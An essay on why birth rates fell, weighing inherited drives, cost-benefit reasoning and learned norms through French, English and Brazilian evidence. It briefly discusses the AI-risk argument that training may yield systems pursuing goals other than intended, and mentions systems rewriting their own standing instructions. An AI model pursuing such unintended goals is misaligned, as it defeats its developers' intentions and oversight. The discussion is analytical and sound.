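# Did people learn to want small families? Contraception, culture and learned goals in humans and AI systems

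## Why falling fertility is a puzzle, and three explanations of it

Over roughly the past two hundred years, people in almost every part of the world have come to live longer and have fewer children. Demographers call this the demographic transition. Death rates generally fall before birth rates do, so populations grow quickly in between. The transition has varied from country to country, yet societies with very different religions, languages and economic histories have converged on families of about two children or fewer.

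The usual measure of fertility is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her fertile years at current birth rates. Statisticians calculate it by adding up the birth rates of women at each age in a single year. The rate therefore dips when many women postpone a first child, even if they later have as many children as their mothers did. The global rate was around 5 in the 1960s, 3.3 in 1990 and 2.2 in 2024, according to the United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025).

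Replacement level is the fertility rate at which each generation produces another of about the same size. It is slightly above 2 children per woman because women bear slightly more boys than girls, and because some girls die before they can have children. In countries with low mortality, it is about 2.1. Fertility is now below this level in 55 per cent of countries and areas, which have more than two thirds of the world's people.

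The world as a whole may now be below replacement too. In *Terra Incognita* (2026), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick put the global replacement level nearer 2.20, since mortality and sex ratios vary between countries, and the current world fertility rate at 2.19 at most. The UN's own figure for the 2026 rate is 2.23, according to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick concede that so small a gap could be due to measurement error. Recent falls in countries that are not rich by Western standards are more telling: Thailand had a rate of 0.87 in 2025, Colombia 1.01 and Iran 1.35. National surveys put the Philippines at 2.7 in 2017 and 1.7 in 2025, according to the Philippine Star's *UN agency* (2026). Human genes do not change appreciably in eight years, so the fall there must have come from a change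 in people's circumstances or their minds.

Evolutionary theory makes falling fertility surprising. Natural selection favours traits that raise inclusive fitness, an organism's success in passing on its genes through its own offspring and through its effects on relatives' reproduction. A niece carries on average half as many of a woman's genes as a daughter does, so helping a sister to raise two extra children passes on about as many of the woman's genes as having one more child herself. We would expect an animal with plenty of food and few early deaths to leave more descendants, but people had fewer children as food became more plentiful and early deaths rarer. In populations that have completed the transition to low fertility, the wealthy typically have no more children than the poor, and sometimes fewer.

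In *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, Colleran (2016) reviewed the evolutionary literature and found no evidence that parents who have fewer children, and provide better for each, end up with more descendants because those children have larger families. One study in her review, by Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, found that low fertility raised the social position of a person's descendants but reduced long-term fitness. Helping relatives raise more children can't explain low fertility across a whole population either, because when nearly everyone has a small family, relatives aren't having extra children to make up for the ones a person doesn't have.

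Not everyone agrees that falling fertility is an anomaly. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* cites analyses in which fertility in industrial populations fits the broad ecological patterns of other human populations and other mammals. This is a good reason to be wary of treating rich countries as a special case. But a population can fit a general trend while its members leave fewer descendants than they could, and that individual behaviour still needs explaining.

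Biologists use the term "evolutionary mismatch" for behaviour that helped organisms reproduce in past environments but no longer does in a new one. Low fertility fits this description on almost any theory of its causes, so calling it a mismatch doesn't settle which theory is right. People might have fewer children because their desire for sex no longer leads to babies, for example, or because they copy people they admire, who now have few children.

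Writers on AI risk cite falling fertility as a precedent. They argue that selection for reproduction produced creatures that do not pursue reproduction, so training an AI system towards one goal may produce a system that pursues another. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *A lot of people want kids*, a page of If Anyone Builds It, the website that accompanies their book. They say people compete far more for promotions and university places than for chances to donate to sperm or egg banks, although the banks pay. In their account, people pursue sex, fame and power, which are at best "messy proxies" for reproductive fitness, and each new technology lets people get more of these while reproducing less. The analogy depends on the historical claim that people's wants stayed the same while technology changed.

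### Three accounts of the decline

That claim is the core of the fixed-drives account, which holds that fertility is low because inherited drives, such as those for sex and status, now operate under new technology and conditions. Our ancestors left descendants if they wanted sex and cared for the resulting babies, whether or not they wanted a particular number of children. There was therefore little selection for a desire for large families itself. Two centuries is too short a time for selection to change this, and efficient contraception now lets people have sex without having children. Colleran observes that many evolutionary psychologists reason this way, but almost no theoretical work spells out the idea for fertility decline.

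This makes the account hard to test, because sex and status lead to different expectations. The sex drive can explain falling fertility only if people began using a contraceptive, or at least a method they had not used before. But if a career now brings the status that a large household once brought, people who seek status will have fewer children even without a new method, by whatever means they already know.

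On the cost-benefit account, people reason their way to fewer children as the costs and returns of raising them change. Parents trade off the number of children they have against what they can give to each. Suppose a couple has twelve units of time and money to spend on raising children. If a child does about as well with two units as with six, it makes sense to have six children. If schooling determines what a child will earn, and the gains continue up to six units, the couple does better with two. Market economies push families towards the second situation by raising the return to education. They also raise the earnings parents give up when they spend time on children, most steeply for those who could earn the most.

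Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016) argue in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* that several factors limited harmful competition between siblings in settings like those of human evolutionary history. The quantity–quality trade-off therefore explains only a modest part of the differences in fertility between individuals and between societies. They see family limitation as clearly strategic only once a population enters the demographic transition.

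Accounts of this calculation also differ on its goal. Economists assume that people maximise their own satisfaction. Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour adjusts to local conditions, assume that people maximise fitness, but smaller families do not lead to more grandchildren, as that version would predict. The economists' version avoids this problem, but it implies that people reason competently towards a goal that selection would not have favoured, and it does not explain where they got that goal.

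According to the learned-goals account, low fertility results from wants and norms that people acquire during life, largely from other people. People learn what counts as a respectable family or a properly raised child, and these standards can change while incomes and contraceptive methods stay the same. Colleran takes an example from Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, two founders of the study of cultural evolution. Most people can become parents, but a company has only one chief executive. Those who win such posts have often delayed or given up having children, and the post makes them conspicuous, so their priorities reach many more people than an ordinary parent's do. Teachers, similarly, show other people's children by example what a long education leads to. On this account, fertility can fall without anyone arguing for small families or even mentioning them, as long as people learn to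 want things that leave less room for children.

The accounts overlap a good deal. A learned norm may spread because people inherit a tendency to copy the successful, and a defender of fixed drives can then reasonably claim that this tendency is itself a fixed drive. Education is a cost to parents and also exposes their children to new ideas. A couple who imitate a prosperous family with two children may be copying all of that family's habits, or they may have correctly taken its prosperity as evidence that two is a good number. Colleran points out that, in this last case, both descriptions predict the same behaviour from the individual couple.

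The newest attempt at a general explanation also mixes costs with norms. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick examined income, housing costs, childcare, women's education and urbanisation, and concluded that none accounts for the worldwide pattern. They conjecture instead that modern life makes a third child expensive and childlessness easy. This has the form of a cost-benefit account, but Qazinform's summary of the paper makes clear that childlessness has become easier partly because the social penalty for it has fallen, which is a change in norms.

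### Observations that would separate them

Individual decisions rarely show which explanation is right, so the useful evidence comes from cases where one proposed cause changed and the others did not.

Timing is the simplest of these. If births fall only once modern contraceptives arrive, that favours the idea that contraceptives let people follow an old sex drive without having as many children. If births fall earlier, modern contraceptives cannot have caused the decline. Colleran notes that all populations have probably tried to control reproduction in some way, and that withdrawal has been critical in many fertility declines and remains so. Withdrawal requires no invention, so where couples relied mainly on it, they could have limited births this way long before many did, and their reasons must have changed. An early decline does not show which reasons changed, however. Rising costs, a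 new norm or a new contest for status could each explain it.

Geography helps separate economic explanations from cultural ones. Suppose two districts have the same wages, schools and death rates but speak different languages. If costs alone drove the decline, fertility should fall in both at about the same time. If it instead falls in poor districts that share a language with an early adopter before it falls in richer ones that do not, then something is spreading through conversation. According to Colleran's review, declines spread to neighbouring groups at successively lower levels of development, especially where people share a language, ethnicity or religion. This is weaker evidence for a cultural explanation than it looks, because unmeasured economic differences may follow the same boundaries, and because people also pass on news about prices and wages in conversation.

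An experimenter can supply contraceptives and change nothing else. A large drop in births would mean that people already wanted fewer children, or at least wanted sex without them, and lacked only contraception. No drop would suggest that a lack of contraception was not what kept births high. The experiment should measure births rather than contraceptive use, which can be badly misleading. Many couples use contraceptives to space their children rather than to stop having them, and in sub-Saharan Africa users often have more children than non-users.

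The opposite case is a change in ideas with no change in options. A television serial or radio programme can reach a village without altering its wages, schools or clinic. If births then fall, that supports the learned-goals account, and the fixed-drives account has trouble explaining the fall. A cost-benefit theorist can still reply that the broadcast gave people new information and they recalculated.

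Whether that reply works depends on what changed in the listeners' minds. A woman who starts taking the pill after hearing that it does not cause sterility has changed a belief, but her aims are the same. A woman who wanted five children and now wants two has changed a preference. Demographers make a related distinction between social learning, in which people update their beliefs from what others tell them, and social influence, in which deference, fear of conflict or the threat of sanctions affects the decision directly. Social influence can change what people do without changing their beliefs or preferences, as when a couple has a third child to placate a grandmother.

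Surveys that ask people how many children they want are the obvious way to detect a change in preference, though people may adjust their answers to fit the families they already have. The United Nations reports that people in low-fertility countries tend to have fewer children than they want and remain childless more often than they intended. In high-fertility countries, unintended pregnancies remain common. Some of the fall from 5 to 2.2 births per woman therefore doesn't reflect people's goals, whether learned or inherited.

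### How a preference gets from one person to another

If people do learn to want small families, it matters a great deal whom they learn it from. Researchers who study cultural evolution call learning from parents vertical transmission, learning from other members of the older generation oblique transmission, and learning from peers horizontal transmission.

Vertical transmission is slow, and it works poorly for a preference for small families because the parents who hold it have fewer children to teach. Imagine a village where half the couples teach their children to have two children, the other half teach theirs to have six, and every child obeys. After one generation the two-child families supply a quarter of the adults, and after two generations a tenth. A preference for few children can only spread if people also learn it from someone other than their parents. Oblique and horizontal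 transmission allow this, and they can spread a preference from one person to many. A teacher with no children, for example, may influence hundreds of pupils. A mother's views on contraception also make little practical difference to her daughter until the daughter is grown, and by then she knows many other people. When an economy is changing fast, her mother's advice may also be out of date.

Two biases in how people copy others matter most here. Prestige bias is a tendency to copy people who are respected or appear successful. The learner doesn't have to work out what made them successful, but also copies much that had nothing to do with it. Family size could be one of the things people copy from a doctor or an official in this way. Conformist bias is a tendency to adopt the most common behaviour more often than its frequency alone would predict. If seven neighbours in ten have large families,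 a person who copied one of them at random would have a large family 70 per cent of the time, while a conformist might do so 85 per cent of the time. Conformity therefore slows the spread of small families while they are rare and speeds it up once they pass some threshold, so adoption follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first and then abrupt.

Neither tendency explains how the first small families came about. Most models of cultural transmission assume that high-status people have fewer children, so, as Colleran says, they don't explain why those people cut back. She separates the origin, spread and maintenance of low fertility, and allows each phase to have different causes. Rising costs or stiffer competition for positions might start a decline among the educated. People whose own costs had hardly changed might then copy them.

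Explaining why low fertility lasts is a separate problem, because families that favour many children keep having them and may pass the preference on. In one of the models she reviews, low fertility lasts only if new ways of life that compete with child-rearing keep appearing.

The division also partly explains why field studies disagree. Behavioural ecologists have worked mostly in populations at the start of the transition, where evidence of social transmission has been hard to find. Studies of populations further along have found strong effects that fit cultural models. Both sets of findings may be right about the phase they observed, but neither should be generalised to the whole decline.

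### Inherited and acquired in AI systems

The comparison with AI requires a similar distinction between what a system starts out with and what it picks up in use. Current AI systems are built on neural networks, programs in which a very large set of numbers, called weights, determines the response to any input. Training adjusts the weights, but ordinary use does not.

A model's behaviour can still change while people use it, because the text it is processing can affect what it does without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning. For example, a language model that is shown a few words in an invented code will often apply the code correctly to a new word, but it can't do this in a fresh conversation without those examples.

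Learning after deployment, by contrast, is lasting change in a system already in use. It may come from updated weights, from notes that an assistant saves on past tasks and reads before each new one, or from a system rewriting its own standing instructions.

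## France and England: births fell before modern contraceptives existed

European fertility began to fall about two centuries before the contraceptive pill became available, according to *Cultural change beyond adoption dynamics* (Alvergne and Stevens, 2021). France was first, and *The Cultural Origins of the Demographic Transition in France* (Blanc, 2023) dates the start of its decline to around 1760, three decades before the Revolution. In less than forty years, French fertility fell to an average of three and a half children per woman, while English women were still having almost six. England's lasting decline did not begin until 1877.

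France was an unlikely place for births to fall first. In 1750 its literacy rate was half that of England and Wales, and its output per person took another century to reach England's 1750 level. About half of French children died before age five, as elsewhere in Europe, and child mortality stayed high until the mid-nineteenth century. If births fall because people become richer, send their children to school and lose fewer of them in infancy, they should have fallen first in England.

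Reliable national statistics for France begin only in the nineteenth century, so Blanc used family trees that people had built from parish registers and posted on the website Geni. He kept 31,553 people whose trees recorded siblings as well as direct ancestors. Family trees are an unrepresentative sample because people without descendants are less likely to be researched. But Blanc's series closely tracks the censuses where the two overlap, and it matches English figures drawn from parish records. There is also independent evidence that the decline began before the Revolution. Louis Henry, a demographer who reconstructed families in forty French parishes by hand, found that it started in the 1770s.

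### A method people already had

Europeans had held births down long before 1760, mainly by marrying late. Women in Western Europe typically married after the age of 23 or 24, and 10 to 15 per cent never married. *Family Institutions and the Global Fertility Transition* (Gobbi, Hannusch and Rossi, 2025) estimates that this custom cut birth rates by 20 to 40 per cent between the fourteenth and nineteenth centuries. In eighteenth-century France, couples also began to limit births within marriage.

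Couples relied mainly on withdrawal, which is mentioned in the Bible's story of Onan, the Talmud and Muslim tradition. Condoms made of linen or animal gut were expensive and uncommon, and Blanc doubts that abortion or infanticide played much part.

But some people may not have known about withdrawal. In 1778 the French writer Jean-Baptiste Moheau complained that "fatal secrets" had reached the countryside and that "nature gets cheated even in the villages". If he was right, some villagers were hearing of withdrawal for the first time, though they could just as easily have learned of it from earlier generations.

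The European Fertility Project was the first systematic attempt to map what followed. Ansley Coale led it at Princeton, and he and Susan Watkins published its results in 1986. To separate birth control within marriage from late marriage, its researchers compared married women's births with the number expected at the birth rates of the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect who did not limit births. If the married women of a district had 600 children in a given period, and women of the same ages would have had 1,000 at Hutterite rates, the district's index of marital fertility was 0.6. In populations that had not begun the transition, such as England's, the index was about two thirds.

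Coale concluded that fertility within marriage falls when three conditions are met: couples must regard family size as something they may choose, see an advantage in having fewer children, and know a method that works. Economists later concentrated on the second condition. Researchers on Coale's project put more weight on culture, and argued that birth limitation had spread from France mostly along cultural and linguistic lines. The censuses they used started too late to show much about how it began there, so they dated the onset in much of France only to "1830 and earlier".

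### The Church loses its hold

Blanc argues that births fell earlier in France because the Catholic Church lost its authority over married couples. During the Counter-Reformation, its campaign against Protestantism from the sixteenth century onwards, the Church put growing emphasis on procreation as the purpose of marriage and condemned withdrawal as a sin. By the middle of the eighteenth century, many French people were paying less attention to this teaching. Wills from Provence, collected by the historian Michel Vovelle, give some idea of the change. The share that opened in secular language rose from 13 per cent in the 1690s to more than 80 per cent on the eve of the Revolution, and far fewer people asked for perpetual masses for their souls.

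To compare how devout people were across France, Blanc used the clergy's responses to a law of 1790 that required them to swear loyalty to the revolutionary state. Historians know how more than 50,000 parish clergymen responded. Blanc assumes that priests were more likely to refuse where their parishioners were devout. Some evidence supports this, since the areas where many priests refused in 1791 also had high church attendance at Easter in 1966.

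He then found the year in which each département, the main administrative unit of France, first had a marital fertility index of 0.5 or less. Départements reached that level about ten years later for every extra ten percentage points of clergy who refused. One where every priest refused would therefore have reached it about a century after one where none did. Literacy, population density and urbanisation had much weaker associations with the date, and none was statistically significant.

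These figures are better evidence of how the decline spread than of how it began. Census data on marital fertility start in 1831, when over a quarter of the départements had already passed the threshold, and the oath came thirty years after births began to fall. Influence could also have run the other way, with couples who practised withdrawal drifting from a Church that condemned them for it.

In the family trees, people born in places where many priests would later refuse the oath had no more children than anyone else before 1760, but had more after it. So the devout regions had not always had larger families. This still doesn't establish whether the loss of faith or the small family came first, because both changes happened in the same decades.

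Blanc's comparison of migrants' children is more persuasive. He studied people who were born in the same district but whose parents came from different ones. They grew up with the same employers, schools and land prices, yet those whose parents came from more devout districts had more children. Some may have inherited more money or different skills, but it is hard to see why these would vary with how devout their parents' districts were. They more likely inherited a view of what married people may decently do. In the June 2026 version of the study, which is still a discussion paper, Blanc (2026) again argues that secularisation explains why births fell early in France.

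### Migrants, languages and the exception of Quebec

Migration also spread the new behaviour. Guillaume Daudin, Raphaël Franck and Hillel Rapoport (2019) studied movement within France in the second half of the nineteenth century, when regional fertility rates were converging. According to Gobbi and colleagues' summary, they found that the decline spread from regions where fertility was already low, especially Paris. It is less clear what the migrants passed on. Beach and Hanlon (2021), in *Culture and the Historical Fertility Transition*, describe it as cultural or economic information, or both. A migrant in Paris might have written to a sister at home that respectable couples there stopped at two children, or that schooling led to better wages and rents were high. Either could have led her to have a smaller family.

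Enrico Spolaore and Romain Wacziarg (2022) traced the decline in fertility across Europe. They used linguistic distance, roughly how different a region's language was from French, as a proxy for its cultural distance from France. Fertility fell first in French-speaking regions, then in culturally similar ones, and last in more distant ones. In their view, economic pressure also lowered fertility, but only where the stigma on birth control had weakened enough.

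Language matters less inside France. Départements whose speech was further from standard French reached low fertility later, but in Blanc's analysis the association disappears once he controls for religion and other local conditions. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect, but it suggests that language differences can reflect other differences that follow the same borders.

The people of Quebec spoke French, but their birth rate did not fall early. Beach and Hanlon suspect that this is because the colony was cut off from France before the Revolution and the Church kept its influence there. On this reading, a shared language helps spread an idea only among people who are in contact and inclined to listen.

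### Land, deaths and schooling

Cost-benefit explanations require that something made large families less worthwhile in eighteenth-century France. The traditional candidate is falling mortality, since parents who expect their children to survive need fewer births to have the family they want. But French fertility fell well before mortality did. The effect of mortality on fertility also seems too small. Gobbi and colleagues cite a study of many countries in the twentieth century in which a 1 per cent fall in child mortality lowered fertility by only 0.14 per cent in the long run.

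The evidence that schooling lowers fertility is stronger, but it comes from other places. When school enrolment rose steeply in Prussia in the mid-nineteenth century, fertility fell by about a fifth. There had been no comparable rise in enrolment in France by 1760.

The best economic evidence for France concerns land inheritance. Before the Revolution, some regions let parents leave the whole farm to one heir, while others required them to divide it. In 1793 the revolutionary government imposed equal shares for all children, daughters included. A couple with twelve hectares could no longer keep the farm whole by leaving it to the eldest. Each child would get three hectares if they had four children, or six if they had two.

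In *Revolutionary Transition*, Gay, Gobbi and Goñi (2026) estimate that the reform reduced completed fertility, the number of children a person ends up having, by 0.5. They compare people who were still of childbearing age in 1793 with people who were already too old, both in places where the law changed the local custom and in places where equal division was already the rule. If a new fertility gap between young and old appears only where the law changed the custom, the law is the likely cause. An earlier version, Gay, Gobbi and Goni (2023), put the reduction at between half a child and one child. According to Gay and colleagues, a key motive for having fewer children was to avoid splitting the land.

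Half a child is a large response to a change in property law, and it is good evidence that French couples calculated when deciding family size. They must also have had some way to limit births, and they used it within their own childbearing years. But the reform can't have started the decline, because births had already been falling for thirty years.

Gobbi and colleagues suggest a model that fits such findings together. Norms, family law and health conditions set a floor under family size, and rising costs cannot push fertility below it. In France, secularisation and then legal reform first lowered the floor, and industrialisation later drove fertility lower. The model organises the evidence without testing it, but it explains how religion could determine when a region's decline began while money and land determined how far it went.

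### The trial of Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant

The birth rate in England and Wales began to fall sharply in 1877, in every region at once and in the countryside as well as the towns. Historians have long looked for a single event behind this abrupt change. Wages and schooling changed gradually and differed a good deal between those places, so they are poor explanations for a fall that began everywhere in the same year.

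In 1877 a London court tried two secularist campaigners, Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant, for publishing *The Fruits of Philosophy*, a short book written in 1832 by Charles Knowlton, a New England doctor. The book argued that couples had a moral right to choose the size of their family and gave basic, partly mistaken advice on contraception. It had been on sale in England since 1834 but had attracted little attention.

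That changed when the authorities prosecuted a Bristol bookseller, Henry Cook, who had allegedly added obscene pictures. He received two years' hard labour, according to the National Secular Society's *The Fruits of Philosophy trial*. The publisher, a friend of Bradlaugh's, also faced prosecution. Bradlaugh and Besant saw an opportunity, so they published a new edition and told the police when and where they would sell it.

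Some 20,000 people reportedly gathered for the first hearing in April. The defendants used the main trial, which lasted five days in June, to argue that smaller families would reduce poverty. The Solicitor-General replied that preventing conception was "contrary both to the law of God and the law of man". The jury convicted them and the judge sentenced them to fines and six months in prison, but an appeal court overturned the verdict on a technicality in 1878. Publishers took the judge's remarks during the trial to mean they could print similar books.

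Newspapers had avoided the subject until then. Beach and Hanlon searched a large archive of digitised newspapers for the defendants' names, the book's title and "population question", the Victorian term for the debate over family planning. They found almost nothing from 1870 to 1876. In 1877, nearly 1,200 articles named Bradlaugh or Besant, and about 800 named the book. One provincial paper complained that the press had brought the case to "the breakfast table of thousands of English families".

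### British families and their neighbours abroad

A trial and a fall in births could happen in the same year by coincidence, so Beach and Hanlon looked for places where people with ties to Britain lived beside people without them. A local slump or a new school law should affect both groups, while news and opinion from Britain should mainly affect the people with ties to it.

Canada was the best case. Until 1876, fertility in mainly British Ontario and Nova Scotia was at least as high as in mainly French Quebec. It then dropped well below Quebec's. Comparing counties, Beach and Hanlon estimate that fertility after 1877 fell by 12 to 13 per cent more in a county of entirely British origin than in one of entirely French origin, a difference of 16 to 18 births a year per 1,000 women of childbearing age. If that difference lasted throughout a woman's childbearing years, she would have about 0.6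 fewer children.

British and French counties might still have differed in ways the census doesn't record, so Beach and Hanlon also compared women within the same county, controlling for age and for the broad type of work done by the head of the household. The estimate shrinks to about 5 births a year per 1,000 women, or 4 per cent. Part of the reduction comes from the method, which misses children who lived with relatives or in institutions. French Canadians may also have followed their British neighbours in having fewer children, in which case the comparison would understate the effect. But economic differences between counties may explain some of the larger estimate, so 4 per cent is the safer figure.

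The evidence from the other two countries is weaker. In the United States, married women with two British-born parents reduced their births by 2.5 to 3.1 a year per 1,000 women, relative to women whose parents came from elsewhere in Europe. In the Cape Colony, now part of South Africa, fertility fell more in districts where a larger share of white residents were British than in districts with more Afrikaners, who were mostly of Dutch descent. The Cape censuses date from 1875 and 1891, so they cannot show that the change happened close to 1877. The consistent direction of the difference across all three countries is more persuasive than the size of any one estimate.

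None of this shows that the trial was responsible, since any other shift in British opinion in the late 1870s could have spread the same way. To test the trial's effect, Beach and Hanlon compared districts in England and Wales where a local newspaper opened between 1875 and 1877, in time to report the case, with districts where one opened between 1878 and 1880. Whether a paper opened just before or just after the trial was largely a matter of chance, and births had followed similar trends in the two sets of districts beforehand.

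Each additional newspaper that had opened in time for the trial was associated with 2.7 fewer births a year per 1,000 women over the next five years. Beach and Hanlon repeated the analysis as if the trial had taken place in other years from 1872 to 1882. New newspapers were associated with fewer births only around 1877 and 1878, so the effect evidently came from something in the news at that time, not from newspapers in general.

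The effect is modest, since 2.7 births per 1,000 comes to less than a tenth of a child over a woman's childbearing years. But people in the comparison districts had also heard of the trial, from older papers, public lectures and conversation, so the estimate measures only the effect of hearing more about it. Beach and Hanlon think the total effect could account for the national break. That is an extrapolation, and they are right to call the trial only a "plausible catalyst", a phrase they keep in the published article (Beach and Hanlon, 2023).

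### Information or permission

The trial could have lowered births by teaching couples how to avoid conception or by persuading them that doing so was acceptable, and the pamphlets did both. Knowlton warned that withdrawal was unreliable and recommended a syringe and a chemical solution. Besant, who wrote her own pamphlet after the trial, favoured the sponge and withdrawal, and misinformed her readers about the safest days of the month. The available methods hardly improved, but more people may have learned of them. Besant's pamphlet had sold 175,000 copies by 1891. The historian Norman Himes estimated that the English bought at least a million such tracts between 1876 and 1891, when the United Kingdom had over 31 million people.

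The newspapers, by contrast, never described contraception. Beach and Hanlon transcribed almost 500 articles. Apart from reporting on the proceedings, these were mostly about whether limiting births was moral. Births nevertheless fell further where there were more newspapers. This suggests that the moral argument had an effect, but it may not have worked alone, because anyone who read about the case also learned that there was a pamphlet to buy.

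Marriage provides a better test. In districts with more coverage of the trial, the number of marriages fell by about 2 per cent, and Beach and Hanlon calculate that this explains at most 30 to 40 per cent of the effect on births. People don't need to know about contraception to postpone a wedding. So to the extent that births fell because there were fewer marriages, the trial must have changed people's view of how large a family they ought to have, or how soon they should start one.

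The rest of the reduction came from married couples. In a VoxEU summary of an early version of their work, Beach and Hanlon report that it came mainly from families with three or more children who did not have another. These couples may have learned a new method or lost their scruples about one they already knew.

The Canadian comparison can't separate these possibilities either, because French Canadians missed both the practical advice and the moral argument. English-language papers in Canada covered the trial, but Beach and Hanlon found no mention of it in the French-language press. French-speaking editors did follow British affairs, and after 1880 they reported at length on Bradlaugh's refusal to take a religious oath in Parliament. They seem to have judged that birth control was not a subject for their readers.

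People can also learn what others think of family planning, as distinct from how to do it or whether it is right. A couple may think it proper to stop at four children but keep having more because they believe everyone they know would be shocked. If most of their neighbours privately agree with them, the rule against stopping survives only because nobody says so, and an event that gets everyone talking can end it quickly. The first version of the study, Beach and Hanlon (2019), *Censorship, Family Planning, and the Historical Fertility Transition*, comes close to this idea when it describes the trial as releasing information on the morality of family planning. The churches' lack of forceful protest also fits, since it would be surprising if Victorian disapproval was as solid as people supposed.

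The trial probably supplied both information and permission. Permission seems to have mattered more, since only permission can explain the postponed marriages, and it was what the newspapers discussed.

### A hidden goal without a new option

Withdrawal separates sex from children, though less reliably than the pill, and French villagers could use it in 1660 as well as in 1790. They should therefore have had small families at both dates if, as the fixed-drives account holds, people had always preferred sex to children and the pill only exposed that preference. A strong sex drive is also no reason to choose withdrawal, which interrupts the pleasure and depends on the man's self-control every time. A couple who keep it up for fifteen years must have some further reason to avoid another child.

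A defender can reply that people did want smaller families but that religion, not a lack of technology, stopped them. Both main historical studies lean towards a version of this. Blanc found that religion affected the timing of the decline more in densely populated places, and he infers that couples there had been having more children than they wanted because the Church left them little choice. Beach and Hanlon think that economic change had already given British families good reasons to have fewer children, but that Victorian norms stopped them from acting on those reasons.

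This reply keeps the idea of a hidden preference but somewhat weakens the fixed-drives account. On this reading, the preference for a smaller family came largely from economic conditions, so it need not be an inherited drive. A learned rule kept people in France and England from acting on it until the rule changed and they came to think they were allowed to use technology that was already old. The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares relies on new technology and has no obvious place for such a change.

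These cases support the learned-goals account less than they might seem to. There is good evidence that people learned a new attitude towards birth control, but only weak evidence that they learned to want fewer children. Nobody asked French peasants or Victorian clerks how many they wanted, and birth registers don't show whether a couple had always hoped to stop at four or had only recently thought of it. These cases also don't rule out an inherited desire for status, which may have led a farmer to use an old method to limit his family so that his sons would inherit a respectable holding.

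## Brazilian television and family size

Brazil's total fertility rate fell from 5.8 in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991, although the government had no policy of limiting births. The military regime that ruled until 1985 wanted people to settle remote areas, and until the late 1970s it treated advertisements for contraceptives as illegal. Over the same two decades, the share of households with a television rose from 8 to 81 per cent, while schooling spread much more slowly.

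In the evenings, most Brazilians watched *novelas*, soap operas that one network, Rede Globo, produced almost without competition. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, used Globo's gradual expansion to estimate whether the network lowered fertility. Their working paper of the same title, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008), describes the method in detail and includes data on the family circumstances of the leading female character in 115 novelas broadcast between 1965 and 1999. Of the characters younger than 50, 72 per cent had no children and 21 per cent had one. In Globo's first decade, when Brazilian women were having about six children, all but two of the novelas had a childless heroine.

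Novela families were small partly because a novela usually follows four or five of them, and the cast becomes unmanageable if any family is large. Some of the writers also opposed the dictatorship and used their plots to criticise traditional values and show women with careers and lovers. But unlike the English newspapers of 1877, the novelas did not explicitly discuss family planning.

### How staggered entry identifies an effect

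Women in areas with Globo's signal had on average 0.3 fewer children than women elsewhere in the same census year. Most of that gap arose because Globo first reached the most developed parts of Brazil, where families were already smaller.

Staggered entry offers a way round this problem. Globo's signal reached different places in different years, covering 4 of Brazil's 3,659 census areas in 1970, about 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. Suppose it reaches town A in 1980 and town B in 1986. Between 1979 and 1982, yearly births per 1,000 women fall from 120 to 105 in A and from 150 to 140 in B. A's lower starting point doesn't matter, because we compare each town with its own past. B's fall of 10 is an estimate of how far A's rate would have fallen without Globo, so the signal may explain the remaining 5. A recession that affected both towns equally would cancel out. Economists call this difference-in-differences.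 With staggered entry they can repeat it for many places and dates, so a coincidence in one year or one town has less effect on the result.

The method assumes that births in A and B would have followed parallel paths if neither town had received the signal. That would be false if Globo had chosen places where births were about to fall. This is less likely because governments handed out broadcasting licences as political favours. In the late 1980s, for example, many went to companies linked to congressmen who then voted to extend the president's term.

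La Ferrara and colleagues also checked the assumption against birth records from ten years before Globo arrived to ten years after, and found no extra decline in births until it came. Fertility was no lower in places that would get the signal later, or in places whose neighbours had it. The neighbour result is useful because a regional boom or a new hospital would probably have affected people on both sides of a boundary.

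Estimates of Globo's effect can also be distorted because towns that already had the signal became part of the comparison for towns that received it later. If Globo's effect on the earlier towns were still growing, their births would be falling faster than births in the later towns would have fallen without television. The estimated drop in births stayed roughly the same size for ten years, so this probably did not distort the Brazilian results much.

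### Two years of schooling

La Ferrara and colleagues used the ages of children living at home in the 1991 census to work out the years in which each woman had given birth. The average chance of a birth in any year was 9.4 per cent. Globo's signal lowered it by 0.55 percentage points, or about 6 per cent of the average. Each additional year of a woman's schooling was associated with a reduction of 0.3 points, so the signal had about the same effect as two more years of school. This comparison slightly overstates television's effect relative to schooling, because the schooling figure holds household wealth constant and so leaves out any effect that education has by making people richer.

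A reduction of 0.55 percentage points a year adds up to about 0.2 fewer children per woman over 35 fertile years. Brazil's total fertility rate fell by 2.9 between 1970 and 1991, so this effect would account for roughly 7 per cent of the decline. Watching presumably had a larger effect, since many households within reach of the signal had no set. The method also misses any influence Globo had on the whole country at once. Even so, television looks like a contributor to the decline rather than its main cause.

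The effect was strongest among poor and less educated women. For a woman with no schooling, the signal lowered the yearly chance of a birth by about 1.4 percentage points. The estimates imply that the effect disappeared somewhere between seven and eight years of schooling. La Ferrara and colleagues suggest that better-off women already knew about other ways of living from print and from people they met.

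The effect also increased with age. The signal had no clear effect on women under 25, but it reduced births by about 7 per cent among women aged 25 to 34 and about 13 per cent among those aged 35 to 44. Nationally, too, women kept starting families at the same age but stopped having children sooner. The average 24-year-old had one child in both 1970 and 1991, while the average for women in their early forties fell from 6.4 to 4.9.

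### Children's names and heroines' ages

Globo might have lowered births simply by bringing television, whatever it broadcast. To find out whether the novelas themselves influenced viewers, La Ferrara and colleagues looked at the first names of children born in about 1994. In 33 per cent of areas with the signal, at least one of the twenty most popular names belonged to a main character in that year's novelas, compared with 8.5 per cent of areas without it. This is good evidence that parents watched and imitated the novelas, though copying a name is a much smaller commitment than having only two children.

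Storylines offer more direct evidence. In years after a novela showed its heroine rising in society, receiving the signal lowered the chance of a birth by about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.3 in other years. These plots appeared in some years and not others, so a steady trend towards smaller families would not produce this pattern.

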